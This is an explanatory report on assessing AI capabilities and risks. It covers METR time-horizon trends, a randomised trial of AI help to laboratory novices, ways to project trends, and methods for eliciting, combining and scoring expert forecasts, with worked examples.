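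Automatic scoring also tilts tests towards tasks with a clear right answer. METR says agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, introduced METR's newest tests in November, and these include more tasks that call for judgement. METR staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google that the famous charts badly overstate what AI can do at work. That data comes from the companies' own records, so it needs outside checking.

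### A trial with laboratory novices

The most direct way to find out whether AI helps people do something is to give it to some of them and not to others. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 77 had internet access and the leading AI models of the time, without safety filters, and the other 76 had internet access alone. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, both groups worked on tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers who judged the results did not know who was in which group.

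Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with AI cutting novices' success rate by about three quarters or making them about 2.6 times as likely to succeed.

The trial was too small to reliably detect the effect Hong and colleagues were looking for. They had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 per cent, but the tasks proved much harder than they expected. At the success rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

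The researchers pooled all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5 per cent probability that the effect was positive. People with AI also got further in 21 of the 22 steps tracked. But the researchers designed the pooled analysis after seeing how few people finished, so it deserves less weight than the analysis they had committed to in advance.

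This is good evidence against the claim that mid-2025 chatbots turned untrained people into capable laboratory workers. The pooled estimate also suggests that an average benefit much above 2.6-fold is unlikely for tasks like these. Participants struggled to get accurate answers from the models, which often suggested wrong DNA sequences, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

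The trial does not show that AI gave novices no help, and it did not cover trained biologists or people using better tools than a chatbot. The researchers left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, so the trial cannot show whether a novice could manage a whole project. Every model in it is now more than a year old, and Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as an estimate of the worst case. One funder, the Frontier Model Forum, is an industry body that advised on the design but had no authority over it.

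An assessment might put the finding like this:

> In the only large randomised trial, AI models from mid-2025 did not clearly change how many novices completed a set of laboratory tasks. The trial was too small to rule out a substantial benefit. We found no comparable trial of newer models.

### How to report a result

A report should say whether each result is a floor or a best estimate. A floor is a level the system has reached and might exceed with more computing power, better tools or more patient testers. A best estimate is what the testers think a typical user would get. If a team treats a floor as a best estimate, it will be surprised when someone tries harder and gets a better result. It will also prepare for too little if it treats a best estimate as the worst case.

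The table sets out the entries a team needs, using the institute's later result on The Last Ones.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| System and date | A newer checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview, spring 2026 |
| Tester and access | UK AI Security Institute, with access from Anthropic |
| Conditions | One simulated company network, up to 100 million tokens per attempt, network access already granted, instructions to attack |
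| Result and interval | 6 successes in 10 attempts, 95 per cent interval 26 to 88 per cent |
| What the testers did not test | Networks with active defenders, alarms that would stop an attack, other designs of company network |
| Floor or best estimate | Floor for weakly defended networks like this one, since results were still improving at the token limit; no estimate for defended networks |

The interval still applies when a result is reported as a floor, because the model may have done better than usual by chance in those ten attempts. Reports of tests by outside organisations also need a line on who could change the text. For example, OpenAI had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol before publication, which METR discloses in its opening note.

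Since many readers will see only the summary, the team should also write a version short enough to go there whole:

> In spring 2026 the strongest model the institute had tested took over a simulated company network with no defenders in 6 of 10 attempts (95 per cent interval 26 to 88 per cent). With more computing power it would probably do better. Nobody has shown that it could take over a well-defended network.

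## Projecting trends forward

A trend projection extends a measured pattern into the future, assuming that whatever produced it will continue. When researchers scored old technology forecasts, numerical methods of this kind predicted the timing of events better than expert judgement did. The calculation is simple, but the choices made before it matter far more, and a reader who sees only the finished line cannot tell what those choices were.

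### How to build a projection

The team needs a measure that researchers have recorded in much the same way for several years and still has room to rise. A benchmark scored from 0 to 100 per cent is a poor choice, because scores must level off near the top even if the systems keep improving. Time horizons have no such limit in principle, though in practice they are limited by the longest tasks in the test suite.

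The team also has to decide how many years of data to use. A long window smooths out flukes but includes years when developers built systems differently, while a short window shows a change of pace but may rest on a handful of models. METR had six data points when it first suspected that progress had sped up in 2024, according to the blog post *METR Time Horizons*.

Then comes the shape of the curve. In linear growth a measure rises by the same amount every year, and in exponential growth it multiplies by the same factor. If a horizon starts at *h*₀ and doubles every *d* days, then after *t* days it is:

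*h* = *h*₀ × 2^(*t*/*d*)

METR fitted three curves to data on models released from 2019 to March 2025. The exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a definite date. METR also rejects the logistic curve, an S-shape that levels off, because its data show no slowing. Fitting an S-curve to its early part is also unstable, since tiny changes in the data move the estimated ceiling enormously. This is a fair reason not to draw a ceiling on the chart, but it isn't evidence that no ceiling exists, because the early part of an S-curve looks exponential.

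Exponential growth is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so fitting the trend means finding the line closest to the points and calculating the doubling time from its slope. GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a horizon of 3.5 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes. That is a 91-fold rise in 986 days, or one doubling every 151 days. METR's fit since 2023 gives 131 days because it also includes the models released between these two.

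The last step is to extend the trend line and state what would make the projection wrong. Small, steady changes in the doubling time can greatly alter the result. Suppose the doubling time starts at 131 days and each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. Three doublings then take 355 days instead of 393, a difference that measurement error could easily hide. But infinitely many such doublings would take only 1,310 days in total, so the horizon would pass every limit in under four years. If each doubling took 10 per cent longer instead, the horizon would keep growing but remain finite at every date. METR notes that in a model built by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, one setting of this kind can move the projected arrival of an "automated coder" from 2028 to 2050.

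### One year on from Claude Opus 4.5

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives doubling times for three windows. The table applies each to Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes, with its 95 per cent interval of 170 to 729 minutes.

| Data window | Doubling time | Horizon one year later | Range from the starting interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 19 hours | 10 to 44 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 37 hours | 20 to 84 hours |
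| Since 2024 | 89 days | 93 hours | 49 to 211 hours |

The choice of window alone produces a nearly fivefold spread, and all three windows are defensible. Adding the uncertainty in the starting point widens the range to about 10 to 210 hours, or from just over one working day to more than five working weeks. This range still leaves out the uncertainty in the doubling times. METR puts the 131-day figure between 107 and 161 days, which by itself gives 26 to 57 hours. It gives no interval for the period since 2024, which is the shortest window and produces the largest projection.

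The choice of tasks also affects the trend. When METR enlarged its suite in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and the one since 2024 fell from 109 to 89. On the new suite, the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 were 35 and 57 per cent shorter and GPT-5's was 55 per cent longer, which made the trend steeper. AI Futures Project's lead forecaster then moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) lists the switch to the new suite among the reasons, so part of a shift of more than a year came from a change of test. The modelling error that METR corrected in March also affects these trends. If the correction shortened the starting horizon by a full 20 per cent, the 93 hours would fall to about 74 before any change in the slope.

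By November 2026 the lines could be checked against a new result. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), relying on a report in The Information, reports that METR's updated results put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at tasks that take a person about a working week, with horizons doubling every 3.6 months. The trend runs by release date, and Astra came out in early September, 283 days after Opus 4.5, when the three lines stood at about 14, 24 and 49 hours. If a working week is 40 hours, Astra was closest to the fastest line, although using the November date would make the middle line look like the better fit. The comparison is loose, because the figure is rounded and second-hand and comes from the new tests that Kinniment and colleagues introduced. Still, the long window looks too slow on any reading. A METR researcher had suspected this early in the year, writing in *I underestimated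 AI capabilities again* that forecasts made only a month before already felt far too conservative.

All three end-of-year projections were above 16 hours, beyond which METR calls its January suite unreliable, and no task in that suite was longer than 30 hours. Without new tests, nobody could have said with any confidence which projection was right. Before publishing a projection, a team should check that somebody will be able to measure the result.

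### A published projection that was too slow

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI systems had an 80 per cent success rate on software tasks of about 30 minutes, and that the task length they could handle at this success rate had been doubling roughly every seven months. If the trend held, systems would handle projects lasting hours by 2027 or 2028. Going from 30 minutes to three hours would take 2.6 doublings, or about 18 months, which points to the summer of 2027.

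The record on METR's chart rose to 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the previous record, as of 20 April, as an hour and a half. So the 18-month projection came true in about three months.

The two figures are not directly comparable, because the 30 minutes came from METR's older suite, before it added and removed tasks. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that the error corrected in March had also made 80 per cent horizons too short, so some of the increase comes from changes in measurement. But even if these changes together doubled the measured horizon, making the fair starting point an hour, the climb to 3 hours 6 minutes would still have taken more than 11 months at seven months per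 doubling. The starting figure may also have been several months old when the report came out, though that would not explain all of the gap either.

The report's arithmetic was sound, and it warned that an 80 per cent success rate is too low for many professional uses. Its mistake was to present only the doubling time from the longest window. METR's original paper had raised the possibility of a faster pace, and a second line on the chart at that pace would have shown policymakers that three hours might come much sooner.

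### Why capability, adoption and harm need separate projections

A time horizon mostly describes software work. METR found similar horizons in mathematics but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require operating a computer by looking at the screen. Assessors should therefore state which kind of work a projection of capability covers.

Adoption has to be projected differently from capability, because a share of firms or people cannot exceed 100 per cent and exponential growth must eventually slow. If 30 per cent of firms use a product and the share doubles every year, the projection reaches 120 per cent in two years. Laws, training and habits also affect how fast adoption grows. Bengio and colleagues report that AI coding assistants spread widely among programmers within one to four years of release, while medical systems that match doctors in research settings often need another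 three to five years for approval, integration and training. A health ministry that planned its staffing from the capability curve would make changes years too early.

A system that does well on benchmarks may still not be ready for an employer to use. Kelly Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI, a research institute, tested six models on its staff's tasks and none met its standard for an employee. The six included the two leading models on Epoch's index of AI capability.

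Harm is harder to project, because it also depends on what attackers want and how defenders respond. A model that finds flaws in a bank's software can help thieves exploit them or help the bank fix them. Sarma and colleagues recommend asking whether a new capability changes the balance between attackers and defenders. The count of incidents can also rise just because a new law makes companies report them. Multiplying last year's online fraud by the growth in time horizons would give a poor forecast, because time horizons barely measure fraud.

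### The case for a slowdown

The main argument for a slowdown is that progress has relied on inputs that cannot keep multiplying. Bengio and colleagues estimate that computing power for the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year. Such a run already costs around $500 million in computing alone, and the next generation may cost $1 billion to $10 billion. If revenue doesn't keep up, investors could stop paying. Models also already train on amounts of text approaching the total supply of high-quality public text. Images, video and AI-written text can fill some of the gap, but developers can check AI-written text most easily in areas such as mathematics and programming. Energy and chip production could become limits too, though the analyses that Bengio's team cites suggest that growth is technically feasible until around 2030.

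Funding has not run out so far. Companies have announced data centres worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and Newsroom America described Anthropic's recent stock market debut as a blockbuster. These limits are reasons to be careful about projections for the 2030s, but much weaker reasons to expect a slowdown next year.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training rewards its successes, gives a more immediate reason to expect a slowdown. *METR Time Horizons* predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of computing budgets. A company spending 1 per cent of its budget on it can increase that spending 50-fold by reallocating funds. Once the share reaches 50 per cent, the company can at most double it, and after that the spending can grow only as fast as the whole budget. This is a good reason to distrust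 the 89-day line as a long-term guide. The November figure of 3.6 months, about 110 days, is a little slower, but the tests changed, so it is impossible to say whether the slowdown has begun.

Naam objects instead that progress on real work is already slow. He calculates that, at an 80 per cent success rate, AI systems can handle tasks of only about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, and that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly from June to October than the METR trend implies.

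Both he and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) can be right, though they seem to disagree. From March to October, the success rate of OpenAI's agents rose from 23 to 46 per cent on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. By a rough calculation with METR's formula, using the middle of each range, the length of task at which the agents succeed half the time rose from about 50 minutes to 2 hours 10 minutes, doubling roughly every five months. The length at which they succeed 80 per cent of the time barely moved, from about 13 minutes to 16. The 80 per cent figures are shaky because they extrapolate from tasks of hours to tasks of minutes, and staff may have changed which tasks they gave the agents. Still, a ministry that needs reliable systems and one that worries about an attacker who can try ten times should use different trends.

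### The case for acceleration

If AI systems speed up work on their successors, doubling times should shrink, and the past trend would understate the future. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes the strongest public evidence, METR's investigation inside Anthropic between August and October 2026. On Anthropic's internal index of benchmark results, capabilities had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to the use of AI, and saw no major brake in the next 12 months. Staff polls suggested the newest model let people work up to 12 times faster, but METR treated these as very weak evidence.

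The finding surprised people who follow the subject closely. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz adds that the acceleration is much clearer when the data include Anthropic's unreleased models, which a government relying on public releases would miss.

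Outsiders cannot check the result, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. METR has little confidence in the 12-month outlook, and warns that the index covers easily verified tasks and that the earlier period may have been unusually slow. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whose work Naam cites, find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR says it is sure that faster growth in computing power is not the cause. The pace depends on investors if spending is the cause, but could reinforce itself if AI is.

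The evidence from OpenAI is milder. The Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that the working time of OpenAI's agents has grown 11-fold, to 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day. On OpenAI's version of Epoch's index, leading models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. Progress is therefore only 17 per cent faster despite the 11-fold rise in working time. This suggests steep diminishing returns, though the periods differ and some of the benefit may be yet to come.

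Staff also told the company that the key ideas behind its recent models came mostly from people. If a project spends half its time waiting for experiments, AI that did everything else instantly could only double its speed. People outside the companies don't have the data to tell whether Anthropic's figure of 1.9 is close to a limit of this kind, or whether AI will soon learn to choose better experiments and need fewer of them.

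An assessment written now should treat the fast trend as a serious possibility for the next year, because the forecasts that proved wrong in 2026 mostly underestimated the pace of progress. It should not treat a self-feeding acceleration as established, since the main evidence for it comes from one company and most of that evidence is not public.

### How to report a projection

A projection should show trends from at least two data windows on the same chart, along with the uncertainty in the starting point. If the writers prefer one window, they should explain why. The central line should never appear alone, even in the summary or press release, because newspapers will copy it.

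The report also needs a date after which its projection no longer applies. METR's fastest and slowest lines differ by a factor of about five after one year, 23 after two and more than 500 after four. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) gives two reasons for not being confident about extending the trend for four years. Growth in computing power might slow by then, and faster-than-exponential growth is also plausible. This data can support numerical projections for about one year. Beyond that, the team can describe possibilities without giving figures in hours.

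A projection written in January 2026 could have read:

> The software tasks that the best AI systems complete half the time have doubled in length about every 196 days since 2019, and about every 89 days since 2024. If growth continues within that range, the best system in late 2026 will manage tasks that take a skilled newcomer 19 to 93 hours. Uncertainty about today's systems widens the range to 10 to 210 hours. These figures do not apply after 2026, or to work other than software and research tasks that a computer can grade. Our test has only 31 tasks longer than eight hours, so we will need new tasks to check the projection. We will revise it if two leading models in a row fall outside the range, or if developers report that AI has changed the pace of their research.

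## Eliciting and combining expert forecasts

Trend lines can suggest the length of task AI systems will be able to complete next year, but not how likely criminals are to use AI to black out a city, because nobody has done that yet. To estimate that likelihood, the team has to ask experts, through the kind of structured elicitation that nuclear regulators used when they lacked data on reactor accidents. The structure matters because ordinary group discussion tends to favour whoever is most senior or speaks first.

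### Delphi, IDEA and Cooke's method

Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. Experts answer a questionnaire separately and anonymously. The organisers send back a summary, usually the median and the range covering the middle half of the answers, and ask people outside that range for their reasons. Everyone then answers again, and the rounds continue until the answers settle. Anonymity lets a junior researcher contradict a Nobel laureate without repercussions. But an expert far from the median may move towards it just to avoid writing a defence, which makes the panel look more certain than it is.

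The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) keeps the anonymity but drops the aim of agreement. Each expert studies the question and answers privately. The experts then see one another's answers and reasons under pseudonyms and discuss them with a facilitator, who tries to clear up misunderstandings and bring out evidence that only some of them have. They answer again in private, and the organisers combine the second answers. For a quantity, experts usually give the lowest plausible value, the highest, their best guess, and how sure they are that the truth lies between the extremes. Giving the extremes first makes them think about how they might be wrong before they commit to a best guess.

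The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method that gives some experts more weight than others. Alongside the real questions, the experts answer about ten test questions whose answers the organisers know or will soon know. For each question, an expert gives a median and a range that should contain the true answer 90 per cent of the time. The organisers score how well the true answers fit those ranges and how narrow the ranges are, then multiply the two scores to get the expert's weight. An expert whose ranges really did contain the truth 90 per cent of the time would miss six or more of ten answers only about once in 7,000 tries, so someone who misses six gets a weight near zero. An expert who always gives very wide ranges also gets little weight, even if every range contains the true answer.

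The evidence for weighting experts by performance is fairly good. In 2017 Abigail Colson and Cooke compared it with a plain average in 33 commissioned studies. They used some of each study's test questions to set the weights and the rest to check the result. The weighted forecasts did better in 26 studies. Their ranges were about twice as informative, though somewhat less well calibrated. However, Cooke has a stake in his own method. Robert Clemen did a similar check on 14 studies in 2008 and found no clear advantage.

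Weighting experts by their scores on test questions helps only if skill at those questions carries over to the real ones. Nobody knows whether an expert who is good at predicting next spring's benchmark scores is any better at predicting epidemics. A government laboratory has an unusual supply of good test questions, because it holds test results that it has not yet published. An assessment team could ask its experts to predict these results and use their scores to weight their forecasts on the real questions. It could then publish the plain average of those forecasts as its main result, with the weighted average beside it so that readers can see whether the two differ much.

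### A three-hour workshop on government AI projects

*The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development* describes a small IDEA exercise that a ministry could easily copy. Anderson-Samways and Delaney ran it for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, to forecast whether the US government would lead development of the first AI system that speeds up AI research tenfold. Participants had to assume that such a system would first appear in the United States by the end of 2035. The project would count as government-led only if the government both decided when to start and stop development and acquired the finished model.

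The organisers listed 82 candidates and invited 26, of whom 11 came, six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy. After training in calibration, participants privately entered their forecasts and reasons in an app. They then saw everyone else's, along with data on who had led the development of 35 American technologies. They discussed the question before giving final answers.

On average, participants put the probability of a government-led project at 34 per cent. The forecasters averaged 28 per cent and the policy experts 40, though the groups were so small that the difference could easily be due to chance. Participants also gave ranges that they were 90 per cent confident would contain an ideally informed forecaster's answer, and these averaged 11 to 61 per cent.

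The historical data did little to settle the question, because the result depended on the choice of comparison set. The government had led 78 per cent of very expensive projects but only 23 per cent of important AI developments. Weighting five such sets equally gave 59 per cent. Eight of the 11 participants raised their forecasts because of the data, but the final group forecast was still far below 59 per cent, mostly because participants expected the government to leave development to companies or to move too slowly.

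The organisers concluded that the workshop had changed few minds, because participants' first forecasts closely predicted their last ones, with an R² of 0.9 (where 1 is a perfect fit). But this shows only that people who started high tended to finish high, not that few people changed their forecasts. If all 11 participants had raised their forecasts by ten points, R² would have been exactly 1.

Two practices in *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* are worth borrowing: checking that each person's forecasts add up, and collecting answers more than once. Participants gave an overall forecast for a government project and separate forecasts for five forms it could take, which should have added up to the overall figure. They matched exactly for seven people and within a point for three more, but one person was eight points out. This check takes almost no effort and catches careless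 answers. Several participants had also misread a question about military control, and a questionnaire sent out only once would have counted their invalid first answers.

### Turning five forecasts into one

Suppose five experts estimate the chance that an AI-assisted attack will cut off power to 100,000 people before 2029, and their forecasts are 2, 5, 10, 30 and 60 per cent. The median, or middle forecast, is 10 per cent, and the mean is about 21 per cent.

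The geometric mean of odds requires first converting each forecast to odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, *p* / (1 − *p*), so the five forecasts become 0.020, 0.053, 0.111, 0.429 and 1.5. Multiplying these together and taking the fifth root gives 0.150, which converts back to a probability of 0.150 / 1.150, or about 13 per cent.

The table gives all three figures and what happens to them when a single expert changes her mind.

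| Forecasts (per cent) | Median | Geometric mean of odds | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 5, 10, 30, 60 | 10 | 13 | 21 |
| 2, 5, 10, 30, 95 | 10 | 20 | 28 |
| 0.001, 5, 10, 30, 60 | 10 | 3 | 21 |

The median suits large panels where some people will have answered carelessly or typed the wrong number. In a small panel its stability is a weakness, because an expert could become almost certain of an attack without changing the median.

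The mean works well when the experts have different theories and the team can't tell whose is right. If each expert is equally likely to be right, the mean of their probabilities is the probability of the event. The mean also preserves a minority's warning, but one alarmist can raise it.

The geometric mean of odds suits experts who hold different pieces of evidence, because each piece shifts the odds by some factor. Its weakness is its sensitivity to extreme forecasts. In the bottom row, one expert's extreme confidence that nothing will happen cuts the result from 13 per cent to 3 per cent, and a single forecast of zero would make it zero.

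The choice of rule can decide policy. Suppose protecting the grid costs £150 million and would prevent £1 billion of damage from an attack. The protection is worth buying if the chance of an attack is above 15 per cent, and of the three combined forecasts only the mean is above that threshold. The team should therefore choose its rule before it sees any forecasts, or it may be tempted to pick the one that gives the answer it wants. For spending against a serious danger, the mean is usually the better default.

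Whatever rule the assessment uses to combine forecasts, the report should print each one, without names if necessary. Five forecasts that include 2 and 60 per cent can have a median of 10 per cent, the same as if all five experts had said 10. The minister could act on the forecast if the experts agreed, but when they differ this much she ought to ask what the expert who said 60 per cent knows that the expert who said 2 doesn't.

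### Scoring a forecast

The Brier score measures how accurate probability forecasts were once the outcomes are known. Each outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and the score is the average squared difference between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes. Scores range from 0, which is perfect, to 1, the worst possible. Someone who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25.

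Epoch AI gives the material for a real example in its review of a survey on what 2025 would bring. OpenAI rates the risks of its models by category, and the survey asked whether it would raise each rating. The median respondent gave a 60 per cent chance that it would do so for cybersecurity, 30 per cent for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and 65 per cent for models acting autonomously. OpenAI raised all three, so the score is:

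((0.60 − 1)² + (0.30 − 1)² + (0.65 − 1)²) / 3 = (0.16 + 0.49 + 0.12) / 3 ≈ 0.26

That is slightly worse than answering 50 per cent each time, and the weapons question accounts for almost two thirds of the total. Three questions about one company's ratings are weak evidence of anyone's skill.

The Brier score is almost useless for judging forecasts of rare disasters. If one expert puts the yearly risk of an epidemic at 0.3 per cent and another puts it at 1.5 per cent, a year without one gives them scores of 0.000009 and 0.000225, both very close to the perfect score of zero. Even if the higher figure were right, there would be a 47 per cent chance of no epidemic in 50 years.

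### How forecasters have done on AI

FrontierMath is a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems with answers that a computer can check. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues cited a study in which experts gave even odds that AI models would reach 55 per cent on its undergraduate-level problems by 2027 and 75 per cent by 2030. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that models had reached 94 per cent on FrontierMath by September 2026. The forecasts and this score may not cover the same problems. Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, also published a corrected version in June 2026, which could explain part of the jump. But the correction would have to be very large to explain a score so far above the 2030 forecast.

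Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and sits on the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, scored the panel's forecasts along with his own. Most panellists expected the best system's time horizon at an 80 per cent success rate to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it did so in spring 2026. Superforecasters, who have outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion by July. In Todd's account, superforecasters and the general public underestimated the pace of progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. Todd chose which forecasts to discuss, but his account is easier to trust because he counts his own among the failures.

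In spring 2026 the institute's panel also gave a median 80 per cent chance that most of its members would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. Assuming they do, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The panel's definition is demanding, so fast progress on benchmarks doesn't prove these dates wrong. But the panel's forecast for a mathematics benchmark was wrong by years, so there is little reason to trust its forecasts about the 2040s.

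Some forecasts have been too high and others too low, as the table shows. The first five rows come from the 421-respondent survey that Epoch AI reviewed. The last row comes from a separate study of the trial in which novices tried to make a virus in a laboratory.

| Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best FrontierMath score, end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| Best score on Cybench, a set of cyber security tasks | 62% | 82% |
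| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks | 88% | 80.9% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | About 0.6% |
| Novices completing all three core laboratory tasks with AI | 27% | 5.2% |

The FrontierMath row is striking because Todd, who was more bullish than most of the institute's panel, later guessed 32 per cent for the end of 2026, a year after the date in that row. Two groups forecast the same benchmark and got very different answers, so an assessment that consulted only one of them could not have known whether it had chosen the more accurate group.

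In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict a trial's results before seeing them. The forecasters expected far too much of AI. Virologists were the least accurate, with a median forecast of 40 per cent for novices with AI. Superforecasters were the most accurate, but their forecast of 16 per cent was still three times the actual result. The groups were small and the differences between them were not statistically significant.

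Superforecasters were the most accurate group on the laboratory trial but among the least accurate on AI progress. This is a problem for weighting experts by past performance, because weights based on either set of questions would have favoured the wrong people on the other.

### The capability that had already arrived

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes what was then the largest study of expert opinion on whether chatbots could help people make biological weapons. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters to estimate the annual risk in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. It then asked how their estimates would change if AI passed particular tests.

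In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the risk at 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI could match the best of several teams of virologists on a test about fixing problems in laboratory experiments. Most participants expected AI to do that only after 2030. The researchers then ran the comparison themselves and reported that OpenAI's o3 model had already matched the top team by April 2025.

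Taken literally, the experts' reasoning implied that the risk was already 1.5 per cent. But when Parry and colleagues later asked their 77 forecasters about a similar epidemic in 2028, the median was again 0.3 per cent. The two groups were mostly different people, and some of the later forecasters may not have heard of the o3 result. Even so, the comparison suggests that experts can call a milestone alarming and then barely change their estimates once it has passed. A team should ask the same people its conditional questions again after the condition comes true. If their estimates don't move, their original answers were a poor guide to what would worry them.

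The experts also thought safeguards would help. They put the risk at 1.25 per cent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. Their estimate fell to 0.4 per cent if, in addition, AI companies blocked attempts to get round their models' safeguards and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. These estimates are useful to a minister, although nobody has tested them.

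### What happens when the two sides meet

METR (2025) worked with the Forecasting Research Institute on a pilot survey of eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters. Participants estimated the probability that, before 2029, a two-year period would bring as much AI progress as the six years from 2018 to 2024. METR measured progress in "effective compute", which combines extra computing power with better algorithms. The median estimate was 20 per cent among the experts and 8 per cent among the superforecasters.

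The survey then asked both groups to assume that AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose to 18 per cent, while the experts' hardly changed, at 20.5 per cent. So most of the apparent disagreement about acceleration was about whether AI would soon be able to do such work, which testers can measure.

The groups disagreed about the probability of extreme consequences, such as a disaster on the scale of Covid or a doubling of the world's energy use in one year. The superforecasters' median was below 0.5 per cent for every event, and the experts' was above 18 per cent. Both groups gave higher figures when they assumed much faster progress, but the gap remained. According to METR, the experts took a threefold acceleration to mean artificial general intelligence, while the superforecasters expected physical limits and human intervention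 to prevent the worst outcomes. METR calls the results only suggestive, since the sample was tiny and some answers differed by several orders of magnitude.

Long discussion has not closed such gaps either. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. By the end, the worried group put the probability at 20 per cent and the sceptics at 0.12 per cent, and neither had moved much towards the other. The best question they found that could be answered by 2030 would have closed only about a twentieth of the gap. The groups were much closer about the next thousand years, over which both thought severe harm from AI quite possible, so part of their disagreement was about timing.

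Test results seem to change experts' forecasts more than discussion does. After 65 of Parry and colleagues' forecasters learned the result of the laboratory trial, 26 lowered their estimate of epidemic risk and nine raised it, and the range of the group's estimates narrowed notably. They had also seen one another's forecasts by then, so the trial may not explain all of the change. Still, an assessment team with a spare month would probably do better to run one test that both sides accept than to hold four more meetings.

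### How elicitations go wrong

People often give ranges that are too narrow, because they imagine the future they expect and then add a small margin. Training and discussion can help. In the workshop on government projects, one of the most sceptical participants went from a range of 2 to 16 per cent to one of 0 to 35, and another went from 0 to 25 per cent to 1 to 40. But the average width for the whole group barely changed, so a team shouldn't count on this. Before asking the real questions, the team can test its experts on ten questions with known answers and tell them how many of their 90 per cent ranges missed the correct answer.

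Shared evidence is harder to spot. Ten experts who have all looked at METR's time horizon chart will make the same mistake if the chart is wrong. Statisticians can put a number on the problem. If the errors of any two experts have a correlation of *ρ*, averaging *n* of them is only as good as averaging this many independent experts:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

If experts' errors have a correlation of 0.5, 11 experts provide about as much information as 1.8 independent ones, and 46 provide as much as just under 2. Inviting more people who have read the same sources therefore adds very little. It would help more to add one person who relies on different evidence, and to ask everyone which two or three facts their forecast depends on most. If nine of ten experts name the same chart, the report should say so.

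The third danger is that the people who accept the invitation are already worried about AI. The 421 people in the survey that Epoch AI reviewed came mostly through a newsletter and posts about AI. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, and three quarters saw more than a 10 per cent chance that this would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. The group forecast benchmark results well, and those with short timelines were about as accurate as the rest. But it overestimated by a factor of three how much the public would worry about technology. A biased sample may distort forecasts of large harms that nobody can check more than forecasts that will soon be scored. The team should publish how many people it invited, how many accepted, and what they believed about AI beforehand, with separate results for the worried and the unworried.

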